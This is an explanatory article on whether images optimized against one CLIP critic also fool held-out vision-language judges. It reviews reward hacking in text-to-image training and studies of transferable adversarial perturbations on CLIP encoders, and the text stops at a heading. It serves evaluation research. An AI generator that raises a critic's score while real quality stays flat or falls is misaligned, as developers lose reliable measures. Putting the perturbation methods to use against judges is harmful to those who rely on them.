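# Do Images That Fool One CLIP Model Fool Other Vision-Language Judges?

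## CLIP, vision-language judges and the problem of a gamed critic

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. OpenAI wanted a general-purpose image recogniser, but the score can also be used to grade the output of image generators, the programs that turn a written prompt into a picture. Many developers also adjust the generator to raise the score. This often improves the pictures, but the score can also rise when the pictures get no better or even get worse. A common check is to score the results with a second model that was not used in the training, but this only works if the images that fooled the first model do not also fool the second.

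### How CLIP scores an image

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. At each training step, the network receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and is trained to identify the real pairs among the N × N possible pairings. The batch size was 32,768, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

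The score for a pairing is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, x for the image and y for the text:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training pushes the cosine up for the N true pairs and down for the N² − N false ones. For image number i, the quantity to minimise is

−log [ exp(cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ]

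where the sum runs over every caption in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. The symbol τ is the temperature, which sets how much a small difference in cosine counts; training settled on 1/100.

Under this formula, the true caption only has to score higher than the others, and at that temperature it can do so with a cosine far below 1. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 and all 32,767 wrong ones have 0.10. The right caption then gets more than 99.99% of the probability, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image search, which works as long as the ranking is right, however small the cosines.

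*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of their shared space. Each encoder starts from its own random weights and maps its inputs into a different narrow cone, and contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart.

So a good match typically scores about 0.3. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who turned CLIP into a standard grading tool, saw raw cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 and never a negative one. They stretched the range with a multiplier:

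CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(x, y), 0)

*Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that published figures come in both versions, around 0.3 without the multiplier and around 0.75 with it. The scale also differs between CLIP models. *LAION-400M* (2021), a public dataset of image-text pairs, dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold its makers chose by looking at examples. DataComp, a later dataset project, kept the best-scoring 30% of its pool. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the cut-off for that 30% was 0.281 with a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and 0.243 with a larger one (ViT-L/14). A score of 0.26 would pass the larger model's cut-off but not the smaller model's, so raw scores from two judges can't be compared directly, though rankings and changes in score can.

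Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to rate machine-made captions. Its scores had a rank correlation of 51.2 out of 100 with one set of expert ratings, against 44.9 for SPICE, an established measure that needs human-written reference captions. When they paired a true caption with a copy that had one noun phrase swapped for a wrong one ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. These results are respectable, but both sets of captions date from before CLIP existed, so no system had optimized any of them to score well on it.

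### The other judges

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, has the same two-encoder design as CLIP but a different training task. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces CLIP's comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no question for each image-text pair. The probability of a match is 1/(1 + exp(−(t · cos(x, y) + b))), where t and b are learned numbers. SigLIP's training images also came from a different web collection, WebLI. The related model BLIP has one part that writes captions and another that checks whether an image and text match. Its training used the first to produce better captions and the second to remove bad pairs.

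All of these measure whether a picture fits some words, which is a different thing from whether anyone would want the picture. Preference models try to close that distance. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, ran a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one. A plain CLIP model predicted the choice with 60.8% accuracy, where guessing gave 56.8%. The team then continued CLIP's training on 583,747 of these comparisons, so that for two images with scores s₁ and s₂ the predicted chance of a user choosing the first is

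exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The result, PickScore, reached 70.5%. Human experts reached 68.0%, though they were friends and colleagues who didn't know what the user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranked the prettier image first even when it was less faithful to the prompt. This small gap between the score and its purpose existed before anyone had optimized images against it.

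HPSv2 was trained the same way, but with paid annotators. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained it on 645,090 choices between pairs of images and kept a further 153,000 for testing. Theaim was to predict human preferences, but these were not always consistent. Annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when comparing a strong generator with a much weaker one, and only 65.2% of the time when comparing two successive versions of the same generator. *ImageReward* (2023) uses 136,892 compared pairs, which annotators ranked after rating each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. It is built on BLIP, while the other two are built on CLIP.

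These methods are still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses either PickScore or a newer preference model trained on about 5 million pairs of public votes, and adds separate scores for whether the requested things are present and the unwanted ones absent.

The last kind of judge is a text-generating vision-language model (VLM), usually a vision encoder joined to a language model. A developer can ask it to score a picture out of ten, or ask a narrower question, such as whether a chair in the picture has four legs. Narrow questions can reveal flaws that don't show up in a single overall score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which grades images against explicit rules, shows a picture optimized for HPSv3, a later preference model. Its overall score is high, but the rule-by-rule grades show that it does well on surface appearance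 and fails on structure and the details of the prompt.

### Generator, critic, judge and quality

G is the generator, which turns a prompt into an image. C is the training critic, the model whose score a developer optimizes G to raise. J is the held-out judge, which scores G's output but has had no influence on G. Q is the true quality, which is what people care about. It can be measured only approximately, by asking people or trying out the product.

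The "no influence" condition applies to model selection as well as training. If a team trains ten versions of G against C and releases the one that J scores highest, the team has used J to select the model, so J is no longer held out. J also stops being held out if a developer adds it to C as a second term in a combined score.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward C while the quality Q it stands for stays the same or falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term only when people judge the images worse, whereas *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any undesirable image that gets a high score. For a question about judges, it seems right to include cases where Q is unchanged, because the rise in C is just as misleading. An exploit is whatever property of the image produced the false rise.

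Suppose a furniture company trains a tool to draw chairs for the prompt "a comfortable wooden armchair", and C is the CLIP cosine between drawing and prompt. At first the tool produces brown lumps that score 0.22. After some training it draws recognisable armchairs that score 0.30, and both C and Q have risen. With more training the score reaches 0.34. The drawing now has lovely wood grain, a plump cushion and warm light from a window, but nobody could sit on the chair because the seat slopes forward and one front leg stops short of the floor.

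The score rose because CLIP's training only required it to distinguish the armchair's caption from thousands of captions for other pictures. Grain, upholstery and a living-room setting help with that, but whether the chair would bear weight rarely does, because nearly every armchair in captioned photographs could bear weight.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their account, a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the critic's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. The results they list include oversaturated colours, grid-like textures and duplicated objects. In the "Janus problem" in three-dimensional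 design, an object grows several fronts because the critic scores only flat views of it. An armchair, for example, might have a backrest on every side.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) compares, in controlled runs, two critics trained on the same preference data, one built on a VLM and the other on an image generator. Both runs eventually fell into reward hacking, and at a similar stage. Faces and objects turned frontal and stiff, invented details piled up, and the pictures drifted towards favoured styles and away from the prompt. These similarities don't yet show that each critic would have been fooled by the images that fooled the other, because two generators can go wrong in ways that look alike to a person while each critic still gives the other generator's pictures a poor score.

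### Three ways to raise the critic's score

A developer can optimize by gradients through the critic. C is a neural network, so it is possible to calculate how its score would change with a tiny change to each pixel, and to carry that calculation back into G. Eyring and colleagues do this without touching G's weights. An image generator starts from random noise, and they adjust the noise ε step by step:

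ε ← ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + Σₖ λₖ Cₖ(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here p is the prompt, η the step size and K a term that keeps the noise close to ordinary noise. The sum is a weighted mix of four critics: CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. They stop after at most 50 steps because the highest-scoring noise would probably yield an image that exploits the critics. Other teams apply the same gradients to G's weights, which changes every image G makes afterwards.

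Search or selection needs only the critic's scores. G makes many images and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording of the prompt and kept the image with the top PickScore. People preferred it to CLIP's top choice in 71.3% of comparisons. Keeping the best of N images makes any particular image at most N times as likely as before. If G draws a certain kind of broken chair once in a million tries, choosing the best of 100 delivers it at most once in ten thousand tries. This limits only rare exploits, so common ones still get through easily.

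In reinforcement learning, G produces a batch of images, C scores them, and an update to G's weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. There is no need to see inside C, so the critic can be a VLM that answers in words. Over many updates G can travel a long way from where it started, and images it would almost never have made become routine. The usual brake is a penalty on that distance, so that training maximises

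average C − β · KL(G, G₀)

where G₀ is the generator before training, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the strength of the brake. Developers also combine several critics, in the hope that their weaknesses don't coincide, which was part of Eyring and colleagues' reasoning for using four. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such combinations only partly solve the problem in reinforcement learning, and that images full of visual artifacts are a common failure across diverse critics.

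Whether the images come from gradients or selection probably matters for J. Gradients can exploit quirks in one network's weights that a second network may not share. Selection works with images that G already produces, so it is more likely to favor something like flattering light, which could raise almost any judge's score. This is a guess about tendencies, and there is no reason to expect a single transfer rate to hold for every pair of models.

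We can still state the question exactly by comparing G's images for the same prompts before and after optimization. ΔC and ΔJ are the changes in the average scores from C and J, and ΔQ is the change in quality. If ΔC > 0 and ΔQ ≤ 0, how likely is it that ΔJ > 0?

P(ΔJ > 0 | ΔC > 0 and ΔQ ≤ 0)

If this probability is close to 0, J nearly always stays flat or drops when the critic is gamed, which warns the furniture company. If it is close to 1, J nearly always rises with C, and the company builds the chair.

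## What it means for an exploit to transfer

An exploit transfers when an image optimized against one model (the source) also misleads a second model (the target) that was not used to optimize the image. For the furniture company, the training critic C is the source and the held-out judge J is the target.

Most research on transfer concerns classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually mislead them with small changes to the pixels. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one, and f for a model's label. They count a transfer from source S to target T when both labels change:

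f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x) and f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x)

Judges give scores, so the definition needs adjusting. Let x be the generator's picture for a prompt before optimization and x′ its picture afterwards. The exploit transfers when

C(x′) > C(x), J(x′) > J(x) and Q(x′) ≤ Q(x)

The same picture x′ has to raise both scores, and the quality Q must not rise with them.

### Three things that look like transfer

Two models can each be easy to fool without the same images fooling both. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs to push each of five classifiers towards a chosen wrong label. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Every altered photograph produced the chosen label on the network it was made for, but only 0% to 4% did so on the other networks. The researchers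 behind CLIPMasterPrints, images optimized from scratch to score well, also attacked several models separately, so success against each model doesn't show that the same image fools them all.

Two models can also share an error that nobody optimized for. If neither C's score nor J's depends on how many legs a chair has, a three-legged armchair can score well with both before any training starts. This shared blind spot becomes an exploit only if optimization leads the generator to it, for example because a missing leg leaves room for a bigger cushion. To avoid counting shared errors as transfer, attack studies often start from pictures that every model labels correctly, as Liu and colleagues did.

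A count of successful transfers can include errors the target network would have made anyway. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares over a hundred attacks, most of them with the same source network. Twelve of these attacks had success rates from 36.5% to 72.6% on an ordinary network, VGG-16, but a target network trained to resist attacks gave wrong labels 39.7% to 40.8% of the time under the same twelve. The resistant network's rate varied so little that it is probably the network's normal error rate.

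Real improvement is the last thing that can look like transfer. If training levels the chair's seat and lengthens its short leg, C and J should both rise even though neither model has been fooled. Pixel studies can usually ignore this possibility, because a tiny change doesn't alter what the picture shows. However, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes changes, optimized to fool many models at once, that developed features meaningful to people. If a picture altered to score as a cat starts to look like a cat, a second model that calls it a cat is partly right. A generator can change anything in the picture, and C and J can agree because of a shared mistake or a better chair, so the company needs people to look at the chairs.

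### Targeted and untargeted transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The "target model" is the model under test in either kind of attack. For classifiers, Katzir and Elovici count a targeted transfer when the target model changes its label to match the source model's.

Untargeted attacks transferred more often than targeted ones in both studies. When Liu and colleagues aimed only for a wrong answer, their altered photographs fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% when they aimed for a chosen label. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested some methods both ways. One method, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image during the attack, fooled VGG-16 in 96.8% of untargeted trials but only 27.2% of targeted ones, even though the targeted version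 had 300 optimization steps and the untargeted one had 10. A stronger method's success rate fell much less, from 95.1% to 80.5%, so targeted transfer is harder but not always rare.

Gaming a critic is a targeted attack, because the optimizer is set up to raise the score. Suppose the altered armchair picture makes J respond as if it showed an orange. An untargeted study would count this as a success, but J's score for "a comfortable wooden armchair" would fall, which would warn the company. A judge can therefore catch gaming well even when the untargeted rate is high. For any one set of pictures, though, the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate, because every targeted success is also a wrong answer and so counts as an untargeted success.

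Most published figures are untargeted. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) say that researchers report untargeted rates to show that an attack works because targeted rates are so low, often without checking which wrong label the model chose. Ozbulak and colleagues checked the labels for 289,244 altered images that had transferred between models. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the model's top five guesses for the untouched photograph. Of the altered dog pictures, 84.6% were classified as another breed of dog. Many successful attacks thus caused mistakes the model was already close to making. A judge might similarly mistake the armchair for a rocking chair, which might hardly change its score.

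The gap between targeted and untargeted transfer narrows when a judge has few possible answers. If J can only pass or fail a chair, the only wrong answer for a bad chair is a pass. But untargeted studies mostly start with a picture the model gets right and alter it so that the model gets it wrong, which for a judge usually means failing a good chair.

Attacks on text-generating VLMs need another definition of success. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the model's output differs at all from its output for the clean image, and a targeted attack as successful only if the model produces the exact target text. Neither definition quite fits grading, because a harmless rewording would count as an untargeted success, and raising a grade from 6 to 8 would count as a targeted failure if the target was 9.

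Targeted rates are also low partly because the optimizer has a single source. Liu and colleagues optimized photographs against four of their networks at once and tested them on the fifth, which gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time. The changes to the photographs were somewhat larger than in the single-source tests, but enlarging the changes hadn't helped there. Developers who train on several critics at once may make exploits harder to find, but an exploit that still fools the combined critics is probably more likely to fool J too.

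### Universal exploits and the perturbation budget

An image-specific perturbation is calculated for one picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads a model when added to many different pictures. Mittal and colleagues call this second case cross-image transfer and distinguish it from cross-model transfer. They also study cross-prompt transfer, where one altered picture misleads the model whatever question accompanies it. A paper can therefore report high transferability without testing a second model.

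Adjusting the starting noise for one drawing, as Eyring and colleagues did, resembles the image-specific case. Training the generator's weights is closer to the universal case, because it can make the same feature, such as warm light from a window, appear in every drawing.

Pixel studies limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget ε. If δ is the change and δᵢ its value at pixel i, the usual rule is

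maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Wang, Ge and colleagues set ε at 16/255, so a pixel with brightness 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up between 104 and 136. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed 38/255 in one of their two attacks so that enough images would transfer for them to study. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root-mean-square change, which was about 23 on the same scale for their single-source images. That is more than an ε of 16/255 allows for any pixel, so the transfer rates from these studies aren't directly comparable.

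A bigger budget increases the target model's errors much more than the source's. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), doubling the budget from 8 to 16 (out of 255) raised the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, but raised the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. An attack can therefore keep improving against other models after it has stopped improving against its source.

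A study of faint pixel noise can't show that image generators' exploits transfer better than the noise does. Generators have no limit on how much they can change the pixels, but they find exploits by changing things like cushions and lighting, which such a study doesn't measure.

### Three measures that can disagree

The most direct measure is the transfer rate:

transfer rate = (images that fool both source and target) / (images that fool the source)

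*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* measures transfer only on images that fooled the source model. Out of 1,000 attacked images, it keeps those that the source classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, then reports the share that the target also got wrong. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) divides by all attempts, including those that failed on the source. If 50 of 100 images fool the source and 40 of those 50 also fool the target, the first method gives a transfer rate of 80% and the second gives 40%.

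Wang, Ge and colleagues report the share of all altered images that the target gets wrong, whether or not the source was fooled. With the simplest attack in their comparison, the target, VGG-16, got more of these images wrong (54.6%) than the source did (49.2%).

Another measure compares the target's performance A, such as its accuracy, before and after the attack:

relative drop = (A_clean − A_attacked) / A_clean

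Work on X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP models, defines attack success rate as the relative drop in accuracy. A fall from 80% accuracy to 20% is therefore a success rate of 75%.

For judges that give scores, it makes sense to ask how much of C's gain shows up in J. Their scales differ, so each gain is first divided by σ, the standard deviation of that judge's scores on ordinary images:

gain ratio = (ΔJ / σ_J) / (ΔC / σ_C)

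A ratio of 1 means J rose as much as C, relative to its usual spread. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of attacks on a deepfake test, also uses a graded measure, the target model's loss (its numerical error) on the altered input. It does not compare that loss with the source model's.

Suppose the company has four faulty chairs, and people find each one as bad after optimization as before. C passes a drawing that scores 0.30 or above, and J passes one that scores 70 or above. The standard deviations are 0.02 for C and 10 for J.

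| Chair | C before | C after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 68 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 74 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 64 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 62 | 56 |

Chairs 1, 2 and 3 fool C, and J passes two of them, so the transfer rate is 67%. J correctly failed three of the four chairs before the exploit and two after it, a relative drop of 33%. C's average score rose by 0.06, which is three standard deviations, while J's fell by 3 points, which is 0.3 of a standard deviation. Dividing J's change in standard deviations by C's gives a gain ratio of −0.1.

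The transfer rate is the highest because it includes chair 2, which J passed before any optimization. The relative drop excludes that earlier mistake. The gain ratio does not depend on the pass marks and reflects J's much lower scores for chairs 3 and 4.

The right measure depends on how the company uses J. If it watches J's average, the fall from 67 to 64 is a useful warning. If it uses J to approve individual drawings, two bad chairs now get through instead of one. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If J's score for every chair had risen from 50 to 65, the transfer rate and relative drop would both be zero, but the gain ratio would be 0.5.

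None of these measures includes Q, so a gain ratio of 1 could come from a perfect exploit or from a better chair. The ratio is also unstable when C has barely changed, because it divides by a number close to zero.

Transfer rates also depend on the choice of test pictures. Katzir and Elovici made 100 alterations of each of 1,000 handwritten digits and found that transfer depended mostly on the starting image. The transfer rates for alterations of the same image had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all alterations. They argue that transfer is a smaller threat than people assume, because an attacker can't know in advance whether a particular image will work. This is less reassuring here, because a generator trained on a critic makes thousands of images and nobody needs to know beforehand which ones will fool J.

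### "A different model" is not one condition

Two models can differ in their random seed (the random numbers that start training), architecture, training data or training objective. They can also share an encoder and differ only in its fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose).

Katzir and Elovici isolated the effect of the random seed by training 100 copies of one network on the same data. Digits altered to fool one copy fooled another 8% of the time on average, or 2% for targeted transfer. With small colour photographs and a larger network, the rates were 36% and 23%. Their explanation is that where training examples are sparse, training barely changes the network's random starting weights, so each copy divides up that region by chance. Their altered images also stayed very close to the point where the source network's label changes, which may have kept the rates low. *Adversarial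 Machine Learning at Scale* found 56% untargeted transfer between two copies of a network with different seeds, using a simple one-step attack.

A bigger difference between models doesn't always mean less transfer. Katzir and Elovici also tried their digits on random forests, which combine many decision trees and aren't neural networks. The digits fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for the near-identical networks. Random forests may be easier to mislead, and a judge that differs from the critic still needs to be reliable.

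The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial images transfer better between networks with similar architectures. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compared 18 ImageNet networks and found untargeted transfer close to 100% within some families of networks, and often much lower between families. Liu and colleagues saw no such advantage among their three ResNets. Images made on VGG-16 fooled the smallest ResNet slightly more often than images made on either of the larger ResNets. Both studies allowed large changes to the pixels, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the disagreement. Belonging to the same family seems to be useful for predicting transfer, but not reliable.

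Training data and objective often change together, as they did between CLIP and SigLIP. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer between copies of a model trained on different data as the easiest, followed by transfer between architectures and then between tasks, for which it reports no working method. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, later achieved targeted transfer between classifiers with no categories in common. Models trained on different labels may therefore still share features that an exploit can use.

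Transfer is a particular concern when two models are fine-tuned from the same encoder. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP, so an exploit that works through parts of the encoder that fine-tuning barely changed could raise both scores. The classifier experiments don't test this case, but a company that trains on PickScore and checks with HPSv2 shouldn't assume the check is independent.

Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests, images optimized on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while images optimized on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found a similar imbalance between VGG-16 and Inception-v2. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives a likely reason. Transfer depends on how strongly the target responds to small pixel changes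 and how much the source's loss varies, and swapping the two models changes both. If drawings optimized for SigLIP fail to fool CLIP, the company still has to test whether drawings optimized for CLIP fool SigLIP.

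## Small pixel changes that fool one CLIP model and then another

Two papers that test transfer between CLIP models seem to contradict each other. One found that pictures altered to fool one CLIP model have little effect on others. The other found a single pattern of pixel changes that cuts accuracy by about three-quarters in CLIP models that weren't used to make it.

Both papers use CLIP as a classifier. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the researchers write a caption for each possible label ("This is a photo of a dog") and choose the label whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. A judge uses the same cosines but usually looks at one caption at a time. Its score can therefore change a lot without any label changing, and accuracy doesn't measure those changes.

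### A faint change made for one model

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) altered pictures to fool one CLIP model and then tested them on three others. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or one step of brightness. Two of the four models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches (16 or 32 pixels wide) and compute how the patches relate. The other two, ResNet50 and ResNet101, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture.

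Such a faint change sharply lowers the accuracy of the model it was made for. ViT-B/32's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 59.9% to 17.4% under an attack aimed at it, and to 1.7% under a stronger attack. But with pictures made to fool the other three models, its accuracy fell by no more than 20% on several datasets. Fu and colleagues call this resistance *proxy adversarial robustness*, because an ordinary CLIP model can stand in for one that has been specially hardened.

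The same thing happened with ALIGN, a separately trained image-text model from Google. On seven datasets, pictures altered to fool CLIP reduced ALIGN's accuracy by between 0.3% and 9.5% of its normal level, or about 3% overall.

Ordinary classifiers did far worse than CLIP models. Images altered to fool a small ResNet cut VGG-16's accuracy from 93.0% to 14.6% and left five other networks with accuracies between 6.4% and 13.0%. Fu and colleagues conjecture that CLIP-style training leaves more room for models to differ. But they don't name the dataset or restate the budget for the classifier test, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the tests.

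Attacks built on ViT-B/32 left the other CLIP models with at least 75% of their normal accuracy, even at the larger perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

### One pattern for every picture

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for a universal perturbation and tested it on nine CLIP encoders not used in the optimization. Five came from OpenAI, one was a SigLIP model, and three were large encoders from other groups. The perturbation budget was 12/255, and they measured the relative drop in performance, averaged over the nine encoders.

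| Source encoders | Drop in accuracy, eight datasets | Drop in accuracy, five of the eight | Drop in finding the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 30.8% | 42.3% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 66.0% | 71.8% |

The five-dataset column is an average calculated from the published figures. It excludes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures, and GTSRB, which contains traffic signs. On those three, a pattern made with just one source removed 72% to 88% of the accuracy. It removed 31.2% on ImageNet and 19.2% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects.

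### How far the two results really differ

Some of the disagreement comes from wording, because the same result can be made to sound reassuring or alarming. An attack that leaves a model with 75% of its original accuracy has a 25% success rate by Huang and colleagues' definition.

The choice of datasets accounts for more of it. Without CIFAR and the traffic signs, perturbations optimized on a single source model reduce the unseen encoders' accuracy by 30.8% at 12/255. Fu and colleagues' figures imply a loss of up to 25% at 8/255. The comparison is rough because they used a different set of eight datasets and calculated a separate perturbation for each picture. Still, both papers suggest that perturbations optimized on only one CLIP model make other CLIP models lose less than half of their accuracy on most kinds of picture.

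The number of source models makes a bigger difference. When Huang and colleagues kept the budget and objective fixed but went from one source encoder to 64, the drop on the five datasets more than doubled. Most of the increase came with the first 16. However, the pools also became more varied as they grew, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from that of variety. The pool of 16 had four encoders from each of four designs, two convolutional and two transformer, and the larger pools added bigger models and more training collections.

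With the pool of 16, using one encoder at each step worked about as well as using all of them together. Choosing encoders at random gave an average drop of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% when the attack favoured encoders it had not yet fooled. Rotating several critics during training would probably give a similar result to training on all of them together.

The effect of budget is harder to isolate because neither paper varies it alone. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the worst reported loss rose only from about 20% at 1/255 to about 25% at 8/255, though for different pairs of models. The classifier work described earlier found a larger effect. Budget probably contributes to the gap between the papers, but it can't explain why Huang and colleagues' figures rise so much at a constant 12/255.

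Transfer also depends on the quality of the attack. Huang and colleagues tested perturbations from earlier methods, including AdvCLIP and C-PGC, on the same nine encoders. Both of these methods had used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as the only source model. The AdvCLIP pattern caused an average drop of 3.1%, compared with 51.6% for the better of the C-PGC patterns. Low transfer from one attack therefore doesn't show that CLIP models share few weaknesses, because the attack may have been poor at finding them.

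Patterns made without a CLIP model can also fool CLIP encoders. One made with three ordinary ImageNet classifiers (DenseNet121, VGG16 and ResNet50) reduced the encoders' accuracy by 50.8%, slightly more than Huang and colleagues achieved with a single CLIP model. A judge may therefore share some of the critic's weaknesses even if the two were trained for different purposes.

All nine test encoders were "unseen", meaning that none was in any of the pools, but several were closely related to models that were. The largest pool included a SigLIP model trained on the same WebLI images as the SigLIP model in the test, and a MetaCLIP encoder trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP encoder in the test. The five OpenAI encoders had no such relative, because no model in the pools was trained on OpenAI's collection. Huang and colleagues report that their attack beat every earlier method on each of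 the nine encoders, including those five, though it may have worked better on some than on others.

### Convolutional and transformer encoders

Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made with transformer encoders could fool convolutional encoders, but those made with convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers. The earlier methods they tested fit this pattern. C-PGC caused an average drop of about 24% when its source was ResNet101 and 50% to 52% when it was ViT-B/16. ETU caused an average drop of 25.2% with a ResNet50 source and 49.8% with ViT-B/16. Seven of the nine test encoders were transformers, so these averages mostly measure how well perturbations from each source transfer to transformers.

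In Fu and colleagues' tests, transformers also kept more of their accuracy under attack than ResNets did. Against images altered to fool ViT-B/32, the ResNets gave less protection than ViT-B/16, even though they differ more from ViT-B/32. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the ResNets being weaker models in general, and suggest choosing a stand-in model primarily for its ordinary accuracy.

On this evidence, a ResNet judge may be easier to fool than a transformer judge if the furniture company's critic is a transformer, as most current CLIP models are. This is despite the ResNet's very different design, which makes it seem like the more independent check.

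### What the patterns look like

Huang and colleagues' untargeted perturbations often resembled buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense lettering, although researchers had expected such perturbations to look like meaningless noise. The patterns became clearer to people as the pool grew and the attack success rate rose.

CLIP's labels for the patterns did not match what people saw in them. When Huang and colleagues added a pattern to the pictures, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of the CIFAR-100 pictures as a ray (the fish) and 87.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures as ships. On a dataset of scenes, its most common label was "cheese factory", which it gave to 30.7% of the pictures. The patterns' appearance seems to depend on the source encoders' training data. Patterns made with four encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial photographs looked like such photographs, even when the attack used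 ordinary pictures.

An exploit that works on many CLIP models is therefore more likely to have a visible structure than one that works on a single model. A generator's exploit might look like decoration or scenery instead of faint static. A person can notice such a structure without being able to tell what the judge classifies it as.

### Pushing an unseen model towards a chosen text

The figures so far are for untargeted attacks, but gaming a critic is closer to the targeted tests in Huang and colleagues' appendix. They used ten target descriptions, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge", six of which came from earlier studies. They made patterns to pull every picture towards each description, then added the description to each dataset's list of possible labels and counted how often the unseen encoders chose it.

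The encoders chose the target for 75.8% of pictures with a pool of 16 source models, 79.7% with 32 and 80.4% with 64. With the largest pool, the rate ranged from 54.5% on photographs of cars to 100% on CIFAR-10, with ImageNet near the bottom at 57.2%. These rates are far above the targeted rates of 0% to 4% in the 2016 study of ImageNet classifiers, which used one source model at a time. Huang and colleagues give no targeted rate for a single source model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using a pool.

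These targeted rates can be higher than the untargeted ones because the perturbations and the measures both differ. The untargeted pattern pushes a picture's embedding away from its starting point in any direction that works, while the targeted one pulls it towards a specific text. The targeted rate is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, whereas the untargeted rate is a relative drop in accuracy.

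Another of their tests is closer to what a judge does. They took a random picture from a collection of 3,900, added the pattern, and ranked the whole collection by how well each picture fitted the target text. By chance, the altered picture would rank around 1,950th. On the unseen encoders, it ranked 233rd on average with 16 sources and 167.5th with 64, ahead of about 96% of the collection.

So the score for the chosen text rose even in models that the optimizer had never used. The comparison was easy, though, since hardly any of those 3,900 pictures can have shown a flying shark. A picture of an armchair has to outscore other pictures of armchairs, which already fit their prompt well, so an increase large enough to outscore unrelated photographs may not be enough.

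### ALBEF, TCL and models fine-tuned from CLIP

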